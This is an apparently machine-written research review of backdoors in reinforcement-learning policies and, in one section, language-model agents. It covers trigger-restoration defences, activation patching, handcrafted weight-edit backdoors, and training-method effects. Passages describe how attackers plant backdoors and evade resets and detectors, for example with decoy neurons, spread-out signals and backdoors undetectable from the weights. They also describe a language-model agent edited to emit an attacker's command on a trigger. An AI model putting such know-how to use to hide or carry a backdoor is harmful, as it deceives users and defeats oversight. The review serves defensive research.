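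The reset could also help the policy explore. A backdoored policy that picks the malicious action with probability 0.999 will try something else only about once in 1,000 triggered steps, so retraining has few chances to discover that another action earns more reward. Disrupting a few strong neurons would make the policy less certain and speed up learning. Performance also improved under the restored trigger without any reset, which counts against this explanation, but the main paper gives no figures for that improvement.

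Resetting randomly chosen neurons as a control would help separate these explanations. The experimenter would reset the same number in the same layers, retrain in the same way, and repeat this with many random sets. A second control would reset the neurons that are most active on clean screens, because removing highly active neurons does more damage than removing less active ones. If either control repaired the policy as well as BIRD did, the choice of neurons would not matter. The experimenter should also measure the trigger's effect after the reset but before any retraining. The main paper reports neither a random reset nor a reset without retraining, though it leaves the details of neuron selection to a supplement.

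*SHINE* uses retraining alone. It retrains the policy against the trigger it has restored, again with a KL limit on clean behaviour, and reports that this protects agents against the same three families of attack. This result fits the finding that retraining alone succeeds when the restored trigger is close to the real one. BIRD's reset may therefore compensate for inaccurate triggers, and it could do so whether or not it targets backdoor neurons.

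Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to evade the reset. In Space Invaders, they trained five backdoored policies with a penalty on large weights, to prevent unusually high activations. The penalty weakened the attack. With the trigger in view, these policies scored 170 on average, while ordinary backdoored policies scored only 19. BIRD raised the average from 170 to 512, while the score without the trigger fell slightly, from 582 to 563.

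This attack was not a very demanding test of BIRD, because BIRD selects neurons by rank, and shrinking all activations by the same proportion leaves the selection unchanged. A stronger attack would spread the trigger's signal over many moderately active neurons and keep other neurons more active as decoys, much as the evasive networks in *Fine-Pruning* used quiet neurons as decoys. The test also did not include retraining without the reset, so the recovery might be due to the retraining.

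### Copying activations between runs

A more direct test would leave the weights alone and change only the suspected neurons' activations while the network processes a triggered observation. The experimenter could ablate the neurons or use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a form of patching in which the network processes the altered input, but the chosen components take the values they had on the clean input.

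Let s be a clean observation, s′ the same observation with the trigger, and a* the target action. The experimenter runs the network on s and saves the activations of a set of neurons, S. The experimenter then runs it on s′, overwrites the neurons in S with the saved values and lets the later layers finish the calculation. The share of the trigger's effect that this removes is

repair(S) = [ p(a* | s′) − p(a* | s′, S copied from s) ] / [ p(a* | s′) − p(a* | s) ]

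If the target action's probability is 0.05 without the trigger, 0.99 with it, and 0.30 with it after the suspected neurons are patched, then patching removes 0.69 of the 0.94 increase caused by the trigger, a repair of 0.73. Because the network was not retrained, the improvement must come from patching those neurons.

The experimenter can also copy in the other direction, from the triggered run into the clean one, and see whether the target action appears with no trigger on the screen. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that the two directions give different information about whether components are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. In the made-up layer of five neurons, the trigger raises the target action's score from −1.56 to 2.61, above the required 2. Nearly all of the rise comes from neurons B (2.96) and E (1.2).

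| Neurons copied | Clean values into the triggered run | Triggered values into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| B | −0.35, normal action | 1.40, normal action |
| E | 1.41, normal action | −0.36, normal action |
| B and E | −1.55, normal action | 2.60, target action |

The action requires the responses of both B and E. If two neurons are redundant, restoring the clean value of one doesn't prevent the action, but copying the triggered value of either into a clean run causes it. Testing neurons one at a time, either only by restoring clean values or only by copying triggered ones, could therefore miss both neurons in a pair.

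The result also depends on the replacement value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, compares replacing an activation with zero, an average, noise, or the value from another input. Zero is the simplest choice but often takes the network outside its normal range, while a value from another input is one the network really produces. Leaving the normal range is a particular concern for the neurons BIRD selects, because a neuron that is always active may never be near zero in ordinary play. Setting it to zero could then stop the malicious action merely by disrupting the policy.

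Edits can make a policy erratic in other ways. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), strong edits to the internal state of a network that solves box-pushing puzzles sometimes led to random actions. A fall in the target action's probability is therefore not enough to show that a reset worked. The patched policy should also choose the action it would have chosen without the trigger.

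To measure the effect on a whole game, the experimenter can repeat the patch at every step. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) does this with language models, saving fresh activations before each new word. With a patch trigger in Breakout, the experimenter would copy the true screen at each step, add the trigger to the copy, run the network on both, patch the triggered run and play the resulting action. This still works when the action changes the course of the game, because the next screen provides a new matched pair. For an LSTM policy, the clean run needs its own memory, built up from the same screens without the trigger.

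The effect of a reset on normal return has to be tested separately. In a clean episode, copying a neuron's value from the matched clean run changes nothing, so every neuron would appear harmless to remove. This test needs a different replacement value, either the neuron's average in clean episodes or its value on a different clean screen. If a set of neurons serves mainly the backdoor, replacing their activations this way should barely reduce reward in clean episodes and should prevent most of the malicious actions in triggered ones.

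Random controls are as useful here as in a reset. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) concerns backdoors in language models and gives a good example. When its experimenters remove a direction r, a fixed pattern across many neurons, they replace the activations h with

h − r (r · h)

where r has length 1. In the controls, they remove the same amount along random directions. A policy experiment could match its random neurons in the same way, so that each control changes the layer's activations by as much as the real patch does.

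Working with directions also avoids the assumption that a simple backdoor must sit in a small set of neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching individual neurons as a special case of patching directions, and notes that directions may be the more natural units. Suppose the trigger moves all 256 neurons in a layer by the same small amount. If their outgoing weights are similar, patching any ten of them would remove only about 4 per cent of the change, while patching one direction would remove all of it.

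### What these experiments find in clean agents

Researchers have done such experiments on reinforcement learning agents without backdoors. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner.

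Researchers studying a maze-solving agent found that in 11 of the 128 channels in one layer, the highest activations follow the cheese around the maze. To test whether these channels affect the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most probable action at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11 per cent. That 11 per cent measures the disturbance caused by copying activations from another maze, so the cheese's location probably accounts for most of the 29-point difference.

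The same design would suit a backdoored policy. The experimenter could patch a triggered run twice, using activations from a different screen without the trigger and then from a different screen with it. If the neurons carry the trigger's signal and little else, the patch from the screen with the trigger should leave the target action in place.

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value, and the agent often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze. The edit scored 0.647 on average in 13 by 13 mazes, on a scale based on the probability of each step along the way. Editing all 11 channels raised this only to 0.695, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. One activation can therefore strongly affect behaviour even when the network stores the same information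 in many places, so finding a single neuron that sets off a backdoor would not show that the backdoor is confined to that neuron.

Another of their edits resembles removing a trigger's effect. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent was playing made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to do so. An experimenter who had only tried adding the vector might have concluded that it was unimportant.

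In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) run the kind of size-matched control that BIRD's main experiments lack. Their agent plays Sokoban, the same box-pushing game, and has 96 channels that carry information from one step to the next. They identified 59 that store the planned paths of the agent and the boxes. Erasing the contents of all 59 lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent. The difference therefore depends on which channels they erased as well as on how many.

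They erased only what a channel had stored and let the network recompute its activation from the current observation, which kept the values closer to those of normal play. By editing the channels that hold the agent's next move, they also made it take a different action of their choosing in about 99 per cent of cases. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that editing a Sokoban agent's internal plan changes the route it later takes.

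In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) searched for the smallest subnetworks that preserve the performance of DreamerV3, an agent with a memory that learns a model of its environment. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters retained full performance, and edits based on them changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90 per cent of cases on average. A similar search in a backdoored policy could look for the smallest subnetwork that still turns the trigger into the target action. Finding one would show that a small set of weights is sufficient for the backdoor, but another set might be too. The experimenter would therefore also have to remove the subnetwork and check whether the backdoor survived.

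No published experiment appears to have used activation patching, or ablation without retraining, to find the backdoor neurons of a trained reinforcement learning policy. The closest work is on language models, where Antoun and colleagues ablated features on triggered prompts and added them on prompts without the trigger. Their method rebuilds the network's activations from the features, which can weaken a backdoor even before anything is ablated, so they report an ablation's effect only if the model still produces the attacker's language at least half the time when it runs on the rebuilt activations with all features intact.

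An experiment on a policy would need a similar check that its procedure works. Patching a whole layer through which all the trigger's information passes should give a repair of 1, and a smaller value would indicate a mistake in the code. Checking that the procedure picks out the right neurons within the layer is harder, because nobody knows which neurons those are in a policy that learned its backdoor through training.

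## Networks whose backdoor neurons are known in advance

Anyone who writes a backdoor directly into a network's weights knows exactly which neurons carry it. Researchers can therefore use such networks to test a method for locating backdoor neurons, by comparing the neurons it flags with the ones they altered. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas and colleagues backdoored policies this way with an attack called InfrectroRL, which alters one neuron per layer. Neither of the defenses BIRD and SHINE could repair these policies.

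### Checking a method against a known answer

Interpretability researchers already test their methods this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes benchmarks built from networks whose workings are known, such as simple programs compiled into weights. With a known answer, as the benchmark *MIB* (2025) points out, experimenters can calculate precision and recall. For backdoor neurons, these would be:

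precision = altered neurons flagged / all neurons flagged

recall = altered neurons flagged / all altered neurons

Suppose a policy has 1,000 neurons, four of them altered, and a method flags 20 neurons, including three of the four. Its precision is 15 per cent and its recall is 75 per cent. Twenty neurons chosen at random would include 0.08 altered ones on average, so the method does much better than chance, although 17 of the 20 neurons it flags are unaltered. A recovery in the policy's returns after a defence can't show how accurately the method locates altered neurons, because retraining may have caused most of the recovery.

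Testing methods on networks with known circuits can also show which method works better. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of finding the circuit, or set of components, that performs a task in a small transformer. An earlier comparison of two of these methods had been unclear, but on networks with known circuits, one clearly outperformed the other (p ≈ 0.0004).

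### One altered neuron per layer

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by editing its weights, without poisoning its training. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, reduced the edit to one neuron per layer and needed no data. InfrectroRL applies the same idea to a policy that someone else has trained with PPO.

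In the edited policy, the altered neuron in the first layer responds only to the pixels where the trigger is placed. It stays at or near zero on ordinary screens and becomes active when those pixels closely match the trigger. One altered neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal and passes it on. The last one raises the target action's score and lowers all others. In a convolutional network, the altered unit is a whole filter instead of a single neuron.

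Suppose three altered neurons all output 0 on clean screens, but output 0.1, 1 and 10 when the trigger is present. All three are dormant neurons and also backdoor neurons. They form a single chain, the simplest possible backdoor pathway, so ablating any one of them should stop the signal.

Some scores would miss part of the three-neuron chain. The Mann-Whitney statistic gives all three neurons its maximum of 1, but the difference of means gives the first neuron only 0.1. Many ordinary neurons may change by more than that just because a patch has appeared on the screen. Vyas and colleagues varied how strongly the first neuron responds to the trigger and found no effect on the return, so the attack works equally well when that response is weak. A ranking of the whole network by activation, like BIRD's, will place the end of the chain higher than the start.

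### Why clean play reveals so little

A neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the next layer, so the network behaves as if the neuron were not there. Vyas and colleagues use this to derive that, without the trigger, the backdoored policy has the same expected return as the original policy with the neurons in the backdoor pathway pruned. This requires the pathway to stay inactive on every clean observation. Cao and colleagues state this condition explicitly for their classifiers, and almost none of their clean test images activated the pathway.

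Cao and colleagues also prove that a test cannot distinguish the backdoored classifier from the pruned one if it uses only the classifier's outputs on inputs that leave the pathway silent, or only the gradients of the outputs with respect to such inputs. Recording activations during clean play would not help much either, because the altered neurons look like ordinary dead ones, and a clean policy can have many of those.

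The pruned policy may still play worse than the original, because the attacker may have overwritten useful neurons. Vyas and colleagues prove an upper limit on this drop in performance, and the limit is lower when the removed weights are small. The theorem covers only a fully connected policy with one hidden layer and normally distributed actions, and they leave convolutional networks to future work. The proof also deals with disconnecting one input from the network, not removing a hidden neuron.

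The limit is also very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent, the expected returns of two policies can never differ by more than 100. The theorem's limit reaches 100 when the policies' next-state probabilities differ by only about 0.005. The measured returns are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

### Results on six Atari games

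Vyas and colleagues evaluated the attack over 150 episodes:

| Game | Normal return kept without the trigger | Return lost with the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 99.25% |
| Breakout | 100% | 98.67% | 99.86% |
| Qbert | 85.21% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 73.41% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 87.25% | 97.64% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 94.36% | 75.63% | 100% |

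Altering one neuron per layer is enough to control a policy almost completely. Scores in normal play did not drop in three games, but they fell by about 15 per cent in Qbert and 13 per cent in Seaquest, where the overwritten neurons may have contributed to play. A user with only the edited policy would have no earlier score to compare it with. In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the policy took the target action on every triggered step but kept about a quarter of its return, presumably because repeating one action still earns some points.

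The paper also compares InfrectroRL with TrojDRL. It reports a surprisingly low attack success rate of 26.9 per cent for TrojDRL in Breakout, whereas Kiourti and colleagues reported 99 to 100 per cent for their targeted attack. The baseline may have been the untargeted version, which has no single target action. InfrectroRL's results do not depend on this comparison.

### Why BIRD and SHINE failed

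Both defences start by restoring the trigger, BIRD from the critic's estimates and SHINE from the agent's failures. Vyas and colleagues applied each to policies with a TrojDRL backdoor and to policies with an InfrectroRL backdoor. The average returns afterwards were:

| Game | TrojDRL, after BIRD | InfrectroRL, after BIRD | TrojDRL, after SHINE | InfrectroRL, after SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
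| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 | 330 | 5.0 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 | 545 | 190 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the InfrectroRL policies still lost almost every point. The result is less clear in Space Invaders, where an ordinary agent scores about 600 and a 73 per cent loss would leave about 160. On that estimate, BIRD recovered roughly a quarter of the lost return and SHINE about 7 per cent. BIRD's results there ranged from 115 to 620, so at least one was as good as normal play.

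According to Vyas and colleagues, the failures occur because existing defences mostly look for triggers in the observations and assume that the attacker poisoned the training. The focus on observations can't fully explain the failures, because both defences dealt with TrojDRL, whose trigger is also in the observations. The assumption about training is a more plausible explanation, at least for BIRD.

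BIRD relies on a critic that has learned to overvalue the trigger. InfrectroRL's attacker never altered any rewards, so nothing would have taught the critic to do this. If the actor and critic share layers, the altered neurons could raise or lower the critic's estimates. BIRD therefore probably restored a pattern unrelated to the real trigger. The paper does not show the restored triggers, so this is an inference, but the result of the reset supports it. If BIRD had restored the right trigger, the last altered neuron should have been among the most active in the network, and BIRD would have reset it and broken the chain.

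Retraining with the wrong pattern would not have helped, because inactive ReLU neurons receive no gradient. Cao and colleagues prove for classifiers that fine-tuning leaves the backdoor pathway's weights unchanged if no training input activates it.

SHINE doesn't use the critic to find the trigger, so something else must explain its failure. It can recognise triggered steps even when the backdoor did not come from training. *PolicyGuard* tested it on backdoors hard-coded as a separate policy that takes over when the trigger appears, and it separated triggered from normal steps in three Atari games with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. SHINE's retraining might therefore be the problem, if the edited policy explores too little to learn better actions. But in Breakout it took a different action on about one triggered step in 700, which should have given the retraining some alternatives to learn from,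 so the cause of the failure remains unclear.

### Seven neurons in a language model

Language models provide a second example of a backdoor in a handful of known neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited a single layer in models that work as agents and run commands on a computer. These models produce text and are not reinforcement learning policies like those that play Breakout or control a car.

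In a model with 8 billion parameters, researchers altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer. They chose neurons that could be silenced with little effect on the model's predictions on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, the seven neurons become active one after another, and each makes the model produce one piece of the attacker's command. The model produced the full command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test cases. In a 27-billion-parameter model with six altered neurons, the success rate was 83.7 per cent with the full training set and 51 per cent with a very small one.

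The edit left traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of the last feed-forward layer, such as whether a neuron's outgoing weights are unusually large or point towards a single word. The detector needs neither the trigger nor the original model. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent. The edited models used for training and testing also came from the same three originals and the same family of edits, so the detector might do worse on backdoors of a different design.

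The detector classifies the whole model and does not list the altered neurons. An exploratory audit came closer to testing whether they can be located. The AI model Claude Opus 5 inspected one edited model and found all seven neurons. However, an example in its instructions happened to name one of them, and a parallel audit of the unedited model wrongly reported tampering.

InfrectroRL might also be visible in the weights. In the published formula, each altered neuron after the first depends on only one neuron in the previous layer, which would be very unusual in an ordinary trained policy. A defender who has the original policy could compare the two files. Without the original, the defender may face an attacker who hides the edit better. Hong and colleagues kept their altered weights within the normal range for each layer, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents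 a backdoor for image classifiers and proves that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can detect it from the weights.

### No one has scored an activation-based locator

No published study appears to have run an activation-based locator on an InfrectroRL policy and compared the neurons it flags with the altered ones. Vyas and colleagues recommend neuron activation analysis as a promising defence and cite the LavaWorld detector, which three of them had built, but they do not test it on their own attack. BIRD ranks neurons by activation, so a list of the neurons it reset would have provided such a check, but the paper reports only the returns.

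Hong and colleagues came closest to testing whether pruning removes filters known to have been altered, though they used image classifiers. They pruned the least active filters, as *Fine-Pruning* recommends, until accuracy had fallen by 5 per cent. The attacks still succeeded 81 to 96 per cent of the time, because the attackers had deliberately avoided less active filters. The success rate measures how well the backdoor survived, but not how many of the altered filters the pruning removed.

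Cao and colleagues report that their backdoor also survived Fine-Pruning, even though the neurons in its pathway are silent on clean images and pruning by low activity should remove them early. A dormancy score therefore might not find InfrectroRL's neurons, and would have to be tested on them.

The LavaWorld detector could also perform poorly because it does not measure how far a neuron is outside its usual range. If the trigger pushed only one of 256 neurons out of range, and the neurons varied independently, the AUC for single steps would be about 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The real figure could be higher, because the patch also affects ordinary neurons and the altered neurons may pass some of their signal to others. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance would probably do better, because it would treat a neuron's jump from 0 to 10 as a large deviation.

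InfrectroRL also provides an unusually good control because the original and edited policies share all their weights except those the attacker changed. Their neurons therefore correspond one to one, unlike those of two separately trained agents. If an experimenter showed both policies the same screens, with and without the patch, each unaltered neuron in the first layer would respond identically in both policies, and any difference in a later layer would have to come from the edit.

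### Planted pathways and trained ones

InfrectroRL shows that a few neurons can be enough for a backdoor, but not that training produces the same layout. Its attacker chose to use one neuron per layer, whereas training on poisoned rewards has no such restriction and could spread the trigger's signal over many neurons, including ones the policy also uses for normal play. Hong and colleagues found a related difference in image classifiers, where a test based on the curvature of the training loss identified backdoors from poisoned training but missed handcrafted ones.

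Gupta and colleagues warn about a similar gap in interpretability research. Compiling programs into transformers produces networks in which most weights and activations are zero, and a method that works on them may fail on ordinary networks. InfrectroRL is more realistic in one respect, because normal training produces most of the policy. But its backdoor pathway has no redundancy, so testing neurons one at a time should find every neuron in it. The same test could miss redundant neurons in a trained backdoor.

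Failure on a planted backdoor is not conclusive either, given how well BIRD repaired the TrojDRL policies. In the 2026 BehaviorGuard study by Yu and colleagues, BIRD also kept the average Breakout score at 404 in a poisoned environment, compared with 445 for the original policy in a clean one.

Gupta and colleagues narrow the gap between networks with known circuits and ordinary networks by training a network to follow a chosen circuit. During training, they swap in activations from other inputs and penalise the network if a swap outside the circuit changes its output. Without this penalty, components outside the circuit still affected the output, so the intended circuit did not fully describe how the network worked. With the penalty, the network followed the circuit, and its weights looked much more like those of an ordinary network.

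A similar method could produce backdoored policies for testing locators. The experimenter would train the backdoor in the usual way but penalise any effect of the trigger that passes through neurons outside a chosen group. They could train three policies, with groups of 5, 20 and 100 neurons, to test whether a locator can distinguish a concentrated backdoor from one that is spread out.

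## What weights and gradients show about how concentrated a backdoor is

When a backdoor comes from training on altered rewards, nobody chooses which neurons carry it, so researchers have to measure where it is. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues tried to locate such backdoors by examining the weights of backdoored policies and the gradients computed during training. They conclude that a trained backdoor normally depends on a small set of weights that matter little to the ordinary task, but that some training methods spread it over more of the network.

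### Nine control tasks and 47 backdoors

The study covers 14,664 cases, each a combination of backdoor, attack, training method and random seed. The nine tasks are four classic control problems (such as balancing a pole on a cart), two physics tasks (landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs) and three robotic tasks (hopping, reaching and running). The policies are small networks with 64 tanh neurons in each hidden layer, trained with PPO.

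Each of the 47 backdoors pairs one or more triggers with target actions. A trigger replaces one sensor reading with a fixed value. In the pole-balancing task, for example, a cart speed of 100 triggers a push to the right. The attacks, TrojDRL and the newer BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, alter at most 0.4 per cent of the training steps. The attacker interferes while the agent is first learning its task in half of the cases, and retrains a finished agent in the rest.

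Ma and colleagues report the attack success rate and the agent's normal performance, which is scaled so that 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the target score for the task. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, an attack counts as successful if the action is close enough to the target action.

### Training methods that keep a network able to learn

The study varies methods that preserve plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. These methods were not designed with backdoors in mind. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, measure plasticity by giving a partly trained network random new targets and checking how well it fits them after 2,000 training steps. Reinforcement learning agents tend to lose plasticity because their targets keep changing, so developers often build in a method to preserve it. Ma and colleagues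 tested seven such methods one at a time and five combinations of them.

ReDo, the reset method of Sokar and colleagues, gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron can then learn something new, and if it always output 0 before the reset, the network's output stays the same. A backdoor neuron could easily count as dormant. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on triggered steps and 0 on all others, triggered steps make up 0.4 per cent of the data, and the average absolute activation in the layer is 0.5. The neuron's dormancy score is 0.004 / 0.5 = 0.008, well below ReDo's usual threshold of 0.1.

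Weight clipping limits the size of every weight. In the version that Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*, each training update ends with

w ← min(max(w, −κs), κs)

where s is the limit on the layer's random starting weights and κ sets how far beyond it they may grow. In a layer with 64 inputs, s could be 1/√64 = 0.125. With κ = 2, a weight of 0.9 shrinks to 0.25, while a weight of 0.1 stays as it is. Elsayed and colleagues argue that very large weights are hard for further training to change. In several simulated bodies, PPO's performance gradually collapsed during long training, and clipping prevented this.

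Four other methods limit weights or activations. Shrink and Perturb scales all weights down slightly and adds a little random noise. Weight decay adds a small penalty for large weights, and layer normalisation rescales the activations in each layer to a standard average and spread. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input.

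The seventh method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), changes the training step. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to find weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

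This strengthens training most in the directions where the loss curves most. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½(10x² + y²). At x = y = 1, the ordinary gradient is (10, 1). Moving 0.1 uphill leads to about (1.10, 1.01), where the gradient is (11.0, 1.01). SAM therefore increases the step by 10 per cent in x, the more sharply curved direction, and by 1 per cent in y.

### A few large weights

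Ma and colleagues publish pictures of the weights in the actor's second layer for a clean agent and a backdoored one. A few weights are much larger in the backdoored agent, so they infer that the backdoor depends on few weights. They also infer that the neurons most strongly associated with the backdoor contribute only weakly to the normal task.

The pictures support the first inference better than the second. The size of a weight does not show how much either behaviour depends on it. Testing this would require ablating the neurons with unusually large weights and measuring both the attack success rate and the normal return. The study reports no such ablation, and neither its main text nor its appendices give a count of the large weights or the neurons they connect. The pictures also show only one example.

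The study reports weight size across many cases as a root mean square over all the weights, which cannot distinguish a concentrated change from a diffuse one. Suppose all 4,096 weights in a 64-by-64 layer have size 0.1. If 41 of them grow to 1, the root mean square rises from 0.10 to 0.14. It rises by the same amount if every weight instead grows by 41 per cent. A better summary would be the share of the sum of the squared weights that comes from the largest 1 per cent of weights. In this example, that share is 50 per cent for the concentrated change and 1 per cent for the diffuse one.

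Research on image classifiers gives some independent support for the link between large weights and backdoors. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) scored the neurons in a classifier by how much the trigger changed their activations, and found that neurons with higher scores tended to have larger weights. This is a correlation across a layer of 512 neurons, so it does not show how many of them the backdoor depends on.

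### Gradients at right angles

The second piece of evidence for concentration compares how training on different states would change the weights. For states sᵢ and sⱼ, let gᵢ and gⱼ be the gradients of the loss with respect to all the actor's weights. The normalised dot product is

DP(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

The cosine similarity between the loss gradients for two states ranges from −1 to 1. If it is positive, a small training step that reduces the loss on one state also reduces the loss on the other, and if it is negative, the step increases the other state's loss. At 0 the gradients are orthogonal, and the step leaves the other state's loss almost unchanged.

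Ma and colleagues computed this value for every pair among 64 states, one of which contained the trigger. In the case they present as typical, the values between the triggered state and the normal ones were close to 0. Training could therefore strengthen the backdoor with little effect on normal behaviour, which would explain how an agent can learn both the backdoor and its normal behaviour.

Orthogonal gradients do not have to involve different weights, however, as an example with only two weights shows:

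| Gradient for a normal state | Gradient for a triggered state | Normalised dot product | Weights involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (0, 5) | 0 | different |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | the same |
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | the same |

In the second row, the products 3 × 4 = 12 and 4 × −3 = −12 sum to zero. The score is therefore the same as for two separate pathways, even though both states use both weights. So the gradients are consistent with a sparse backdoor but do not prove that there is one.

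Normalised dot products near 0 are also common in large networks. The pole-balancing actor has about 4,600 parameters, and two random directions in a space of that size have a normalised dot product within about 0.03 of zero 95 per cent of the time. It is therefore essential to compare the results with the values among normal states and with the values for a clean policy that receives the same altered reading. The clean policy matters because, in any network, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so a cart speed of 100 will change the direction of the gradient whether or not there is a backdoor.

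The idea of orthogonality comes from image classifiers, and whether it holds there depends on the trigger. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, averaged the gradients over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 triggered ones and measured the angle between the two averages. They treat angles of about 70 degrees or more as orthogonal. The angle was 79 degrees for a classifier whose trigger was a small patch, but 43 degrees for one whose trigger combined ordinary image features, almost the same as the 42 degrees for a clean classifier.

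The angle was also correlated with how easily the backdoor could be removed. Fine-Pruning cut the patch trigger's success rate from 100 to 1.5 per cent, but the combined-feature trigger's rate fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. An in-distribution trigger for a policy resembles the combined features more than the patch, so its gradients may well overlap with normal ones. Most triggers in *Angel or Demon* are extreme sensor readings, so the study is a poor guide to in-distribution triggers.

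### How the training method changes the backdoor

In the published example, spectral normalisation raised the gradient values between the triggered state and the normal ones from near 0 to near 1. Ma and colleagues conclude that the backdoor changed from a sparse pathway into a dense one that shared weights with normal behaviour.

The value near 1 is good evidence that weights are shared in this example, because it requires the two gradients to use the same weights in nearly the same proportions. It doesn't show that the gradients use many weights, since two gradients confined to the same five weights could also produce a value of 1.

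The mechanism Ma and colleagues propose is also doubtful. They write that spectral normalisation gives more relative importance to a matrix's smaller singular values, but it divides the whole matrix by one number, which leaves the ratios between singular values unchanged. Singular values of 8 and 2, for example, become 1 and 0.25, still a ratio of four to one. Any change in the ratios must come from the training that follows. This agrees with *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which attributes the method's benefits to a change in how training proceeds rather than to a smoother network.

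If the layout of a backdoor depends on training, its strength might as well. When the attacker started from a finished agent, the attack success rates were:

| Training method | Classic control | Physics | Robotic | Average over the nine tasks | Normal performance, robotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 0.44 | 0.745 |
| ReDo | 0.736 | 0.213 | 0.152 | 0.43 | 0.605 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 0.726 | 0.195 | 0.108 | 0.40 | 0.516 |
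| Weight clipping | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.36 | 0.544 |
| Weight decay | 0.720 | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.43 | 0.611 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.41 | 0.568 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.631 | 0.243 | 0.157 | 0.39 | 0.565 |
| SAM | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 0.48 | 0.814 |

Clipping reduced attack success the most, by an average of 17.46 per cent in relative terms, from about 0.44 to 0.36. In their lay summary, Ma and colleagues say that most of the methods give slight protection.

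If the backdoor depends on a few unusually large weights, clipping the weights should damage it more than normal behaviour. Yet normal performance fell by 20.19 per cent, slightly more than attack success did. In the physics tasks, attack success rose with clipping. In a further test on those tasks, the TrojDRL attack succeeded more often under each of five weight limits than without clipping.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that normal behaviour needs many weights to work together while a backdoor needs few, so training can quickly rebuild the backdoor after each round of clipping. They also argue that the small number of weights makes the backdoor fragile. Both claims may be true, but together they can explain the result whether or not clipping weakens the backdoor, so the clipping results are a weak test of how concentrated it is.

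The effects of ReDo and clipping are hard to interpret because the attacker keeps training on triggered steps while they are in use. ReDo, for example, hardly changed attack success in any group of tasks. Training may have restored the backdoors after each reset, or they may not have used dormant neurons. A clearer experiment would apply either method once to a finished backdoored policy and test it before any further training.

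SAM is the exception among the seven methods. In the robotic tasks, it raised average attack success from 0.178 to 0.326, and normal performance also rose. Most of the increase came from the TrojDRL attack, whose success rate rose from 0.344 to 0.778. UNIDOOR's rose from 0.264 to 0.384, BadRL's stayed below 0.06, and SleeperNets' fell slightly. In the classic control tasks, SAM lowered average attack success.

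Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to SAM enlarging training steps in sharply curved directions. They prove that a triggered state has more influence on a SAM step than on an ordinary one. For this proof, they assume that the gradients of all triggered states point in the same direction, that the loss curves upwards in this direction, and that this curvature does not mix with that of the normal task. The proof therefore explains how SAM could help a backdoor that already has this simple form, but it is not evidence that trained backdoors have it.

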